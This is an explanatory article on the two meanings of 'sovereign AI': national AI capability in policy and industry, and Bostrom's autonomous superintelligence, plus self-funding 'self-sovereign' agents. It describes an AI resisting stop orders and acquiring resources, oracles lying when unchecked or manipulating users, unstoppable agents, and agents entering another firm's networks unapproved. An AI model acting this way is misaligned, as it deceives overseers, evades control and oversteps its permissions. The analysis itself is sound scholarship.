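# "Sovereign AI": national capability and Bostrom's autonomous superintelligence

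## What are the two meanings of "sovereign AI", and where does the national one come from?

"Sovereign AI" has two established meanings. In government policy and the technology industry, it is a country's capacity to develop, run and govern artificial intelligence with infrastructure, data and people under its own control. In writing on AI alignment, it is an AI that pursues broad objectives in the world on its own judgment, without waiting for commands, a sense that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). For example, a technology ministry official who read "The country plans to deploy a sovereign AI by 2030" would probably picture a language model trained by local engineers and run in a domestic data centre, while a reader of Bostrom would think the government planned to put a machine in charge of something very large.

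The readings differ over who is sovereign. In the policy sense it is the country, and the AI is something the country has, much as a sovereign wealth fund is a fund that belongs to a state. In Bostrom's sense it is the AI. To keep them apart, call the country's capacity *national sovereign AI* and the autonomous machine *Bostrom's sovereign*. (Since 2025 some writers have also used "self-sovereign" for AI agents that pay for and maintain their own operation.)

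An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as running programs or placing orders, whereas a plain chatbot only replies. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value.

### What a state wants when it asks for sovereign AI

In political theory, sovereignty is final authority within a territory, which no higher power has the right to overrule. Ray (2025) starts from this definition in *Sovereign remedies*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but points out that the concept is flexible. What counts as a state's territory has changed over time, and some bodies, such as the European Union, have authority over some matters but not others.

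The political scientist Stephen Krasner clarified the idea of sovereignty in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) by separating authority from control. Authority is a recognised right to act, and control is the power to act, with or without that right. A government may have the right to police a mountain border but too few guards to do it, while the smugglers who run the passes have control without authority.

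Krasner also distinguished four things that states call sovereignty, and *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies them to AI. Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to regulate what crosses a border, which for AI is largely data. It concerns only control. Domestic sovereignty covers how public authority is organised within a state and how effectively that authority controls what happens there. Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from a state's authority structures. Yew and colleagues include under it the fear that foreign models will come to dominate a nation's language and culture. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which small countries seek in AI by forming coalitions.

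Most governments that ask for sovereign AI already have the legal authority to regulate AI within their borders. They lack control, because a few foreign companies train the leading models and decide who gets access to them. Yew and colleagues give a Korean example. GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, answered a question by treating the ownership of Dokdo as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The South Korean government does not accept that there is a dispute, and the answer spurred Korean efforts to build domestic models. The government had undisputed authority to pass laws about chatbots in South Korea, but it had no control over what an American product told Korean readers.

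### Roots in data and digital sovereignty

Indigenous nations in Canada have asserted sovereignty over their own data since 1998, against the federal government's claims and under principles of ownership, control, access and possession. This is among the earliest uses of sovereignty for data that Yew and colleagues record. They trace states' claims to "internet sovereignty" to a 2010 Chinese government white paper, *The Internet in China*. The core idea is that a country should be sovereign over the internet inside its borders and process its residents' data there.

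Two related terms, data sovereignty and digital sovereignty, developed alongside "sovereign AI". Ray defines data sovereignty as a country's legal jurisdiction over all data that people and firms generate within its boundaries. Digital sovereignty is the wider assertion of state control over flows of information. Technology companies adopted these terms early. Ray quotes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, telling a European think-tank summit in June 2020 that digital sovereignty initiatives pursued privacy, national security and local economic opportunity, and that his company should advance all three.

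*AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), notes that these earlier debates never settled on stable definitions of sovereignty. The vagueness helped governments gather broad support for quite different policies, from secure 5G networks to rules that keep data in the country. It also let authoritarian governments describe censorship and surveillance in respectable terms. The word was still vague when people began applying it to AI.

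### Britain in 2023

British writers had used the phrase "sovereign AI", and the idea behind it, for most of 2023 before Jensen Huang made the phrase famous. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips do much of the world's AI computing. He is often credited with the idea, as in The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments*, according to which he "began peddling a new idea" late in 2023 that he called sovereign AI.

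On 22 February 2023, about nine months before Huang's first known use of "sovereign AI", the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published *A New National Purpose* through the Tony Blair Institute. Blair and Hague (2023) asked the government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" for public services, and to reserve some supercomputing capacity for "sovereign large language models". They argued that if such systems were soon to underlie the whole economy, relying entirely on outside providers would endanger both national security and competitiveness. They also wrote that the country's "sovereign AI capabilities" were eroding as foreign buyers took over British start-ups, so they were already using the words "sovereign AI" together, though to describe capabilities.

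The UK government took up the language within weeks. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it promised to build the country's "'sovereign' national capabilities", with "sovereign" in quotation marks in the original.

By July the phrase could stand alone. Girolami and Wooldridge (2023), in *A sovereign AI capability for the UK*, wrote that "any version of sovereign AI" would involve compromise, and they were unusually concrete about which compromises. Both worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. On the strictest reading, they said, the UK would control the entire supply chain, which was not feasible, since the country had no suitable plant for making the processors. They then compared what a government could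 actually buy:

- **Build a British model from scratch.** This would need around 100 well-paid researchers and developers and at least 18 months, even with unlimited money, and it would cost more than the taskforce's £100 million.
- **Adapt a partner's software.** A trusted company would supply the code, and the models would run on British data in secure British data centres. The taskforce's budget would probably cover it.
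- **License a finished product.** This carries the least risk, but Girolami and Wooldridge found it hard to regard as sovereign at all, because the UK would not own the technology "in any meaningful sense".

In Krasner's terms, each successive option gives the state less control but leaves its authority unchanged. Girolami and Wooldridge also argued that money alone would not be enough, because a successful private British company could be sold abroad the next year. A sovereign capability would therefore need to be either protected by law or based mainly in the public sector.

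In October 2023, still before Huang, a coalition on data and AI governance within the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum gave another definition. Its text, which Ray quotes, described AI sovereignty as a country's ability to understand AI systems and build them without giving up "control, agency and, ultimately, self-determination over such systems". This definition gives the country agency over the AI, which is close to the reverse of Bostrom's sovereign.

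### Nvidia makes it a product

Huang's earliest known use of the phrase was on 17 November 2023, when he spoke by video link to a conference in Paris. According to Nvidia's account of the event, he said that every region and every country "needs to build their sovereign AI". His hosts were from the iliad Group, whose subsidiary Scaleway had just brought online a supercomputer with 1,016 Nvidia processors.

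He returned to the theme four days later, on a 21 November call with financial analysts (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). VentureBeat's *Why countries are in a race to build AI factories* quotes him as saying that countries had realised they must not export their knowledge and culture "for somebody else to then resell AI back to them". On the same call Colette Kress, the company's finance chief, estimated that the market would be worth several billion dollars over the next few years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter was already a record $14.51 billion, according to The Stack's *NVIDIA sees a sovereign AI infrastructure race*.

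Huang brought the phrase into general use with a speech at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 12 February 2024. He told the delegates that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence. According to Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO*, the company's report of the event, he advised a hypothetical leader of a developing nation to begin by putting the country's language and culture into its own large language model, which he said was "not that costly" and "also not that hard". Seven months earlier, Girolami and Wooldridge had reached a rather different estimate for a rich country, though they were pricing an equivalent of ChatGPT and Huang did not specify the size of his model.

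Nvidia's formal definition followed in a company blog post, which DFRLab's *The sovereignty trap* (2024) dates to 28 February. Lee, in *What Is Sovereign AI?*, defined the term as a country's ability to make AI with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". Later writers have often quoted this definition, and it is the closest the national meaning has to a standard wording. It also reflects Nvidia's interests as a seller, since it requires a country to have its own infrastructure but does not specify who makes the chips inside. It covers producing AI but not governing it, which the United Nations coalition had put at the centre. By May 2024, DFRLab notes, Nvidia was presenting sovereign AI to investors as one of its multibillion-dollar lines of business.

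Yew and colleagues think this commercial origin matters because it lets private suppliers define sovereignty on their own terms. They compare the situation to the Middle East in the twentieth century, where concession agreements gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land and so limited what the host states could do on their own territory. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, since the oil companies extracted a resource and AI companies offer to supply one. In both cases, though, a state could sign a contract in the name of independence and end up dependent on the company.

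Jang (2025) reaches a similar view in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, a study of every article in the Nexis Uni news database that contained the phrase "sovereign AI" as of 19 April 2025. She read them using critical discourse analysis, the study of whose interests a way of speaking serves, and infrastructure studies, the study of who owns and runs the underlying systems. She found that the phrase evokes autonomy while often masking deep dependence on transnational firms, above all Nvidia, and that it helps justify public spending. The corpus is strong for tracking the phrase but weaker for tracking the idea, because the search would miss articles that used only terms such as "sovereign capabilities" or "sovereign large language models", as the British texts often did. Discourse analysis can show how officials and companies talk about dependence, but measuring that dependence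 requires other evidence.

### The national meaning in 2026

"Sovereign AI" is now a popular term, but Stanford HAI found that governments and companies use it for incompatible things. In the "harder" version, a country makes every component of its AI at home, which most countries cannot afford. In the "softer" version, it accepts foreign suppliers but tries to keep some strategic control and regulatory leverage over them. This risks a false sense of security, because the suppliers keep leverage of their own. Companies that buy "sovereign AI" often want to run a system on their own premises and avoid being tied to one vendor, for reasons unrelated to national independence.

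Definitions of sovereign AI also differ at each layer of the technology. Stanford HAI observes that sovereignty over computing power might depend on where the data centre stands, on the nationality of the firm that owns it, or on the nationality of the chip supplier. Whether the Italian example in Lee's post counts as Italian sovereign AI depends on which test one applies. It is a supercomputer planned to produce the first language model natively trained in Italian. Fastweb, the company building it, is a subsidiary of Swisscom, which is majority-owned by the Swiss government, and the processors are Nvidia's.

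Stanford HAI proposes replacing the question of how to control AI with the question of which dependencies a government wants to change, at which layer, and why. A year earlier, Ray had tried to preserve a single definition with four components: legality, economic competitiveness, national security and "value alignment". By "value alignment" she means that models should fit a country's political and constitutional values, which is narrower than what alignment researchers usually mean. Her definition permits foreign partners, so a country could meet it without owning much.

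The Tony Blair Institute, which published the call for sovereign systems in 2023, now argues for restraint. In February 2026, its *AI isolationism would be a mistake* announced a report concluding that no country can be fully sovereign on AI and that trying to control all the infrastructure may weaken a state. The change is smaller than it looks, because Blair and Hague had objected to becoming "entirely dependent" on outsiders and never proposed doing without them.

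The British government also uses the phrase in the name of its Sovereign AI Unit, which launched in April 2026 with £500 million. The unit backs domestic start-ups so that Britain will be, in the government's words, "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Called the UK Sovereign AI Fund on its website, it works like a state-backed venture-capital firm, offering investment, fast-track visas and up to a million hours of processor time. It is less clear what would count as success, though a letter from Kendall, the technology secretary, to a parliamentary committee lists among its answers a definition of sovereign AI capability and an account of how to measure it.

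The unit has also shortened its name to "Sovereign AI". On 11 November 2026 the government announced an investment in Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London, under the headline *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. A reader who knew only Bostrom's meaning would think that one of the investors was an AI system.

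## What did Bostrom mean by a "sovereign"?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes a sovereign as a superintelligence with "an open-ended mandate to operate in the world" and broad objectives that might lie very far in the future (p. 148). The term appears in chapter 10 (pp. 145–158 of the first edition), where he sorts possible superintelligences into four types, or "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. He warns in an endnote that these names are only labels and should not be taken seriously as analogies (p. 285), so "sovereign" here does not mean a king or a country.

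### The four types

An oracle only answers questions (p. 145). A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another (p. 148), while a sovereign keeps acting without commands. A tool is an AI that is not designed to pursue goals (p. 157).

Suppose a health minister wants to reduce deaths from malaria. If she has an oracle, she types in a question, such as which measures would save the most lives on her budget, and reads the answer, which might be a list of districts to spray first or the design of a new vaccine. Her staff decide whether to believe it, and nothing happens until people act on it. She also has to choose the question carefully, because an accurate answer may not help her. For example, the cheapest way to lower the number of recorded deaths may be to stop recording them, which would save no lives.

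If she has a genie, she gives the order and the genie chooses how to fulfill it. It buys bed nets, hires spraying crews, and perhaps breeds mosquitoes that cannot carry the parasite. When it has finished, it waits for her to decide on the next command.

A sovereign would act without the minister's order. If its builders had given it the objective of improving human health, it would work on malaria first if it judged that the best place to start, and move on to tuberculosis when it saw fit. The minister could still send it a request, but the sovereign would treat that as one more piece of information about what people want. The important human decision would be the builders' earlier choice of objective.

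A tool might be a program that forecasts outbreaks from rainfall and clinic reports. One of the minister's epidemiologists would run it, look at the map, change an assumption and run it again. People decide at every step, and the program has no goal of its own, not even reducing deaths.

### What each type lets people control

The preceding chapter of the book deals with the control problem, which is how people could stop a superintelligence from doing things they don't want. Bostrom divides the possible methods into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. Boxing, a form of capability control, confines the AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel, such as text on a screen. Domesticity, a form of motivation selection, gives the AI goals that severely limit the scope of its activities (p. 143).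 An AI that only answers questions can stay in a box, but one that acts freely in the world cannot, so the choice of type determines which precautions are available. Bostrom considers this the real difference between oracles, genies and sovereigns (p. 150).

Each of them could largely imitate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately bring about. A genie is an oracle in practice if its owner only commands it to answer questions. An oracle can stand in for a genie if the minister asks for step-by-step instructions and her staff follow them. She could even ask it for the source code of a genie. Bostrom notes that an oracle restricted to yes and no could also supply the code, given enough questions of the form "is the nth symbol of the code a zero?" (p. 285). An oracle's safety therefore has to come from the precautions around it, not merely from the fact that it only answers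 questions.

Bostrom describes several such precautions (pp. 146–147). The designers could limit the oracle to a stored copy of the internet and a fixed number of computing steps. They could give it the goal of answering a single question and then shutting down, which removes any reason to steer people towards easier questions later. They could also build several oracles with slightly different code and data, prevent them from communicating, and look at an answer only when all of them agree. Isolated oracles would find it hard to settle on the same lie, because a question has many misleading answers but only one true one. Even an oracle that nobody trusts could be useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof. People could also check a random sample of answers, but this would be evidence only about the answers they are able to check, since a deceptive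 oracle might tell the truth in those cases and lie in the rest.

Building a genie means giving up most of the protection that confinement offers. Bostrom imagines a genie that can build things only inside a sealed space, behind a wall loaded with explosives, but doubts that the wall would hold a superintelligence with versatile tools and materials. Even if it did, people would gain little over having an oracle produce a blueprint that they could inspect and build themselves (p. 148). A sealed genie also could hardly carry out orders that require work outside, such as fighting malaria.

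Bostrom's summary of the three types (pp. 156–157) comes to this:

| Type | Boxing | Domesticity | Power for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Fully applicable | Fully applicable | Great power for the operator |
| Genie | Partly applicable, if its workspace is limited | Partly applicable | Great power for the operator |
| Sovereign | Inapplicable | Mostly inapplicable | Potentially great power for the sponsor, but the operator cannot hijack it once it is running |

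Bostrom says that boxing may work for tools, depending on how they are built, but he doubts that a superintelligent tool would remain a tool. The proposal to build AI as a tool came from Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom Bostrom cites, and it starts from the observation that ordinary software poses no threat to humanity. Bostrom replies that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that people survive its failures because it is weak (p. 151). A general-purpose AI would have to search for solutions that its programmers could not specify in advance, and a powerful search can find solutions that nobody wanted.

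His evidence is a set of small experiments with evolutionary algorithms, which generate designs at random and keep the ones that score best. In one, researchers wanted a circuit that would oscillate, but withheld the seemingly indispensable capacitor. The winning design looked to them as if it should not work, but it had turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio aerial that picked up signals from nearby computers (p. 154). Bostrom worries that a far stronger search might also plan its own work, and that the plan might begin with acquiring more computers and removing the people who could interrupt it (p. 153). He concludes that it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where programmers can inspect them (p. 155). The examples do show that search produces surprises, but the recommendation is weaker than it was in 2014. It assumes that an AI's values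 are cleanly separated from its beliefs, and the developers of today's large neural networks have no known place to inspect those values.

### The thin line between genies and sovereigns

A genie that took its orders literally could be lethal, because the order "Reduce deaths from malaria" is satisfied if everyone dies of something else first. Bostrom therefore wants a genie that obeys the intention behind a command, an ideal he calls a "super-butler" (p. 149). But a superintelligence that understood the minister this well could also predict her next command, and it is hard to see what anyone gains by making it wait for her to give it. He also argues the converse, that a sovereign would behave like a genie if its final goal were to obey the spirit of the commands people would have given a genie. Such a sovereign could ask them whenever it was unsure.

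According to Bostrom, telling a genie to stop works only for benign failures, such as when it has misunderstood which province the minister meant. If completing the current command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore a later order to stop (p. 149). A genie built so that it cannot disobey a new command could still act to prevent anyone from issuing one (p. 285).

Another safeguard is what Bostrom calls a genie-with-a-preview, which describes the likely results of a command and asks for confirmation before it acts. He points out that designers who could add this to a genie could also add it to a sovereign (p. 149), so it does not separate the two types. In *Superintelligence 15* (2014), Katja Grace, a researcher who ran an online reading group on the book, doubted that a preview would catch the errors that matter most. She argued that the future is large and a conversation is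 short, so the AI would have to pick out the few details that might upset the user. If it is wrong about the user's values and does not know it, it will leave those details out. A preview helps only where the AI is unsure whether the user would object to some feature of its plan.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, is more hopeful about genies, which it calls task-directed AGIs (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad, roughly human abilities). Users would give such an AI orders of limited scope, which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort. The minister's order fails that standard because deaths can nearly always fall a little further, and "distribute two million bed nets by June" would be better. The entry suggests that a task-directed AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign, partly because it could consult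 the user before and during a task. But the AI must first notice that a situation is ambiguous, which is much the same difficulty that Grace raised about previews.

Bostrom also mentions that a genie could make its changes in stages, with a review after each (p. 156). This looks like the more practical safeguard, because the minister would be judging actual results in one district rather than a forecast. It would not protect against a genie that behaved well only until the last stage.

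### Why a sovereign is not plainly the most dangerous type

Judged by confinement alone, an oracle would be safer than a genie, and a genie safer than a sovereign. But Bostrom also considers that people can misuse a machine that works perfectly (p. 150). An oracle or a genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it, perhaps enough to dominate everyone else. A minister could use an oracle to design a vaccine, and her successor could use it to design a weapon. The oracle's makers could have it accept questions only from a designated authority, but somebody might corrupt or blackmail that authority (p. 285).

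The builders of a sovereign could design it so that no person or group has special influence over what it does, and so that it resists later attempts to change its goals. They could also define those goals indirectly. Bostrom's example is telling it to bring about "whatever is maximally fair and morally right", which nobody could spell out beforehand. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own position in it. Rivals may find it easier to agree on building a sovereign if they cannot tell which of them it will favour.

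Bostrom adds a more technical objection to some oracles and genies. An AI whose main goal is to give correct answers, or to have little impact on the world, has different goals from the people who built it. With enough care this difference should cause no trouble, but one could argue that it is unwise to introduce any difference at all (p. 150).

Clay Farris Naff, a science writer who commented on Grace's notes, drew on history to reach a similar view. He thought an ambitious man in charge of a superintelligent oracle was likely to become a dictator, and saw this as a reason to want an AI with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command.

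The argument is a good reason not to treat "human control" as if it did not matter which humans have it, but it has a serious limit. A sovereign that resists corruption will also resist correction, so its builders have to get its goals right on the first try. Bostrom thinks this is necessary for every type, but perhaps most for a sovereign (p. 157). The protection also works only against people who come along later. If the sponsor writes its own interests into the objective, the sovereign will defend them as firmly as it would have defended fairness. Bostrom leaves open how the types rank on safety and says the answer may depend on the conditions in which people deploy the AI. He is more critical of the genie, which he regards as a compromise between an oracle and a sovereign that may share the disadvantages of both (p. 158).

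### How little the definition requires

Grace thought the four types differed along two scales. Goal-directedness is how far an AI acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting to inputs or following rules regardless of the consequences. Oversight is how much continuing say humans have in what it does. A sovereign is strongly goal-directed and has little oversight, while a genie is also goal-directed but humans oversee it. Tools are low on goal-directedness. People usually supervise them closely but don't have to, and Grace imagined an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers and writes popular books without trying to achieve anything by it. Oracles fit the scheme badly, since some are tools and others are tightly constrained genies.

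The scales improve on the list of types by allowing for degrees. A company that checks its AI's work every hour, then every day, then once a quarter is moving it from genie to sovereign, but the AI doesn't cross over on any particular day. Grace expected some pressure in that direction, because supervision takes people's time and slows the AI down, so closely supervised AIs might lose out to more autonomous ones.

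She also noted that "sovereign AI" sounds grander than it is. She wrote that "You would be a sovereign AI if you were artificial," and that an AI that works in an office and never takes over the world would count as one.

Grace's paraphrase is nearly right. It keeps the autonomy and the possibly long-range objectives but omits two of Bostrom's conditions, an open-ended mandate and broad objectives. An AI that processes invoices all day without supervision does not meet these conditions, but one that runs the office as it thinks best might. An artificial version of the reader would qualify more easily, since most adults decide for themselves what to do with the next ten years. The two conditions also help assess a commenter's suggestions that self-driving cars and automated trading systems are present-day sovereigns. A car that takes a passenger to an address and then waits for another is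 a genie. A trading system runs without commands, but its objective is very narrow.

Even in its strict form, Bostrom's definition concerns how much latitude an AI has, whereas Nvidia's definition of national sovereign AI concerns what a country has of its own. Bostrom's definition doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent or to rule anyone. The chapter is about superintelligences, and a superintelligent sovereign could well end up in charge of everything, but that would follow from its abilities and goals. Bostrom also applied the labels to weaker things. He called a pocket calculator a very narrow oracle (p. 146) and suggested that the world economy is a bit like a weak genie, which can deliver a pizza on command but not peace (p. 285).

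By Bostrom's definition, a government might use a sovereign, but so might a charity or a shipping firm. The ordinary meaning of the word suggests a government, and a retrospective on the book in Quillette (2024) described sovereigns as "digital government". It compared oracles to question-and-answer systems like ChatGPT, and genies to customised chatbots that can act.

### The vocabulary since 2014

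Use of the taxonomy has been uneven. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called the distinction between oracle, genie and sovereign really useful, but said he had avoided it mainly because "genie" sounded unprofessional. He suspected that many others had done the same. If he is right, the reluctance to say "genie" also made "sovereign" less common, since the three terms make most sense together.

The term "oracle" has lasted better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, uses it for systems that answer questions, possibly at a superintelligent level, without pursuing goals of their own. Bostrom's usage is a little broader, since his oracles may well have a goal, such as giving truthful answers. The report contrasts oracles with "agentic" systems, which plan autonomously and pursue long-term goals.

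They do not think the contrast is sharp. They argue that a language model answering questions in a world that persists between questions is still an agent, whose only actions are pieces of text. Even if it aims only to predict accurately, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had made a similar argument in an old reply that Grace reproduced, saying that an AI that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think.

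"Agentic" also covers both genies and sovereigns in Bostrom's sense. Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. An AI agent that does this on an engineer's instructions and then waits for the next job is a genie, however long the job takes. If the same agent had a standing mandate to improve the company's software as it saw fit, it would be much closer to a sovereign.

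## Where do the meanings meet, and have writers confused them?

Writers rarely confuse the two meanings outright in print. Most use one and never mention the other, and a few connect them on purpose. The most likely mix-up is a glossary entry that seems to attribute the national meaning's popularity to Bostrom's meaning.

Three questions help to tell which meaning fits a given system:

- Who controls the infrastructure? If the country that uses the system does, it is national sovereign AI.
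- Who decides what the system does next? If the system itself does, under a broad and open-ended mandate, it is Bostrom's sovereign.
- Who pays for the system, and who can stop it? If it pays for itself and no single person or organisation can shut it down, it is a self-sovereign agent.

The answers can vary independently, as these four invented cases show:

| Invented case | Who controls the infrastructure? | Who decides what it does next? | Who pays, and who can stop it? | Meaning that fits |
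|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tax ministry's chatbot, trained and run in the ministry's own data centre | The state | The citizens who ask it questions | The state | National |
| An agent that manages a dentist's office as it thinks best, running on a foreign company's servers | The foreign company | The agent | The dentist pays and can switch it off | Bostrom's |
| An agent that answers legal questions for a fee and spends the fees on its own computing | Several hosting companies | Its customers | It pays, and nobody can stop it alone | Self-sovereign |
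| A domestic system with a standing mandate to run the national economy | The state | The system | The treasury pays and can switch it off | National and Bostrom's |

The office agent can still be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense even though the dentist can turn it off, because his definition concerns the agent's mandate. The legal adviser is only an oracle in his taxonomy, even though nobody can turn it off.

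The national meaning and Bostrom's both apply to the economic planner, so its government could correctly call it "our sovereign AI" in either sense. The state owns every server, but the finance minister may not know about a new tariff until the system announces it. In Krasner's terms, the state keeps its authority over the economy, but its control depends on whether the off switch works. thomaster's *The State–AI Merger*, a Substack essay from July 2026, describes governments moving in roughly this direction as they acquire computing power, models and autonomous agents that "could make human judgment optional".

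### Agents that pay their own way

Blockchain developers describe some AI agents as "self-sovereign" because the agents hold their own cryptographic keys and can pay for their own computing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns this usage into a definition with four properties. Operational independence is the ability to carry out tasks without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy is the ability to earn and spend enough to keep running without a fixed sponsor. Persistence means the agent does not depend on one host, so no single actor can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability is the ability to change strategies and tools as conditions change.

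Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and give a threshold for the financial part. An agent is self-funding over some period if

E[R] ≥ C,

where E[R] is its expected revenue and C is its operating cost, which includes running the model, using paid tools, renting servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. At about a dollar an hour, the cost they quote for one cheap system, an agent running around the clock would need to expect at least $168 a week. They also mention an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That would cover the bill, but one good week is weak evidence of what an agent can expect to earn.

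An agent can pass this threshold and still be easy to stop, for instance if only one company hosts it and that company closes its account. An agent can also be designed to pay its own costs while its developer keeps a way to hinder it. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, all copies of an agent share a wallet with the developer, who can withdraw the money. Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sovereign agent when they wrote in April 2026.

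Their analysis covers only agents whose developers set the top-level objective, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and which do not rewrite it. The builders of Bostrom's sovereign also choose its objective, so this limit does not by itself separate the two. The breadth of the mandate matters more. An agent told to "make money" by whatever means it judges best is much closer to Bostrom's sovereign than one that may earn money only by answering legal questions.

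In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) define "agentic sovereignty" as an agent's capacity to persist, act and control resources without others being able to override it, because of the infrastructure it runs on. They distinguish this from autonomy, which is acting without continuous human direction. An agent on an ordinary cloud account may be highly autonomous, but it is not sovereign in their sense because the cloud company can shut it down. A program that follows rigid rules can be sovereign if nobody is able to turn it off. In Bostrom's sense, the cloud agent could be a sovereign if its mandate were broad enough, but the rule-following program could not.

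Sovereignty of this kind can be partial. Hu and Rong give the example of Truth Terminal, a chatbot that operated its own social media account and obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. The platform could have suspended the account at any time. Another agent, Freysa, was sovereign only over a prize fund. People could change its decisions about the money only by persuading it.

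Hu and Rong also know the political meaning and deliberately depart from it. They argue that a state's sovereignty rests on recognition and institutions, while an agent's rests on the technical properties of the systems it runs on. They do not suggest that such an agent has any right to rule. Krasner would call this kind of sovereignty control without authority, and the control need not extend beyond the agent's own operation.

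The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball dated 1 September, distinguishes "sovereign" from "rogue" AI. Ball's example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents entered the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face, without any human's knowledge or approval. He calls the agents rogue for this, but not sovereign, because they were still running on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have shut them down. An agent that paid its own bills through lawful work would be sovereign without being rogue. Ball thinks a ban on all self-sovereign AI would be a mistake, partly because it would push agents that could earn money lawfully towards crime.

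Ball credits the term "self-sovereign" to Dawn Song, one of Qu's co-authors, but he changes its meaning a little. In the version of his essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he explains operational independence as an AI's ability "to decide what it wants to do". Qu and colleagues require only that the AI can perform tasks without real-time oversight. Other writers use the term even more loosely. The blog New Savanna (2025) quotes the AI policy researcher Séb Krier on people who imagine future AIs as "self-sovereign entities with their own goals and incentives", a picture he doubts. In this sense, an AI can be self-sovereign no matter who pays for its computing. This is close to Bostrom's meaning, though the AI's goals may not be ones that its builders chose.

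Ball very likely knows the national meaning. According to his *Biography*, he was the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan at the White House. But the essay never uses "sovereign" in that sense. No example has surfaced in his other writing, though he has written so much that one may exist.

Governments have their own reasons to ask who can stop AI. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat worries that the US government will control the "on-off switch" if economies come to depend on models made and regulated in America. Consensus Drift's newsletter article *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* (June 2026) draws a similar lesson from a US order that on its face affected only one class of users. Other countries could infer that any AI controlled by an American provider can be shut off.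 Some might then give up on their sovereignty efforts, while others might speed them up.

A government that buys foreign AI fears that someone else could shut the system down, whereas Hu and Rong worry about agents that nobody can stop. Guarding against the first risk could increase the second, so a country that made its AI very hard for outsiders to shut down would want to be sure that its own government still could.

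### One headword, two definitions

The two meanings coexist when writers use one without referring to the other. A text is ambiguous if its wording allows both and only the context shows which one applies. A writer confuses the meanings by taking something true of one and applying it to the other.

Reference entries are a good test because a dictionary normally lists both senses of a word. *Sovereign AI*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines the term as an AI that acts autonomously in pursuit of "potentially long-range objectives". In the entry's revision history, the editor Pablo cited pages 148–150 of Bostrom's book and listed oracle AI and tool AI as related entries. Like Grace's paraphrase, the definition leaves out the open-ended mandate.

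Metavert's *Sovereign AI* defines the same term as a movement by nations and regional blocs to develop their own models, data and computing. It covers France's Mistral, the Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates and India's language programme, Bhashini. It also raises the practical objection that a national programme with a $1 billion budget would be competing with American laboratories that spend $10 billion on a single training run. Metavert answers that a national model has to excel only at what matters most to the country, such as its languages and defence.

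You On AI's *Sovereign AI* extends the national meaning to communities and compares it to infant-industry protection, the policy of sheltering a young industry until it can face foreign competitors. Its precedents are German textiles in the 1830s and South Korean semiconductors in the 1980s. The two meanings clearly coexist in these sources, since neither Metavert nor You On AI mentions an autonomous AI with its own mandate, and the EA Forum entry doesn't mention countries.

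A website's subject doesn't reliably indicate which definition it will give. AgentWiki's *Sovereign AI* gives Nvidia's definition almost word for word, although it is part of a wiki about AI agents, where a reader might well expect Bostrom's meaning or the self-sovereign one.

Glenn K. Lockwood's *Sovereign AI*, a personal reference page, calls the phrase a "tagline" for national supercomputing projects and says the United States has no such project because all AI is American by default. Lockwood also quotes a Canadian definition of a system that is located and governed in Canada and ensures "decision-making authority and agency". Out of context, those words would also fit Bostrom's sovereign, but the ambiguity is small because the rest of the definition makes it fairly clear that the authority is meant to be Canada's.

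*Sovereign AI*, by the technology research institute Envisioning, comes closest to confusing the two meanings. The 2026 version defines the term as an AI that can decide and act independently of human oversight. It says the term became more common in safety and governance debates in the early 2020s, partly because of advances in language models and autonomous agents, and now appears in policy discussions. The phrase did spread through policy at about that time, but mainly in the national sense. You On AI says it entered common policy use in 2022–2023 and attributes this to national AI strategies, so the two glossaries give different causes for what looks like the same rise.

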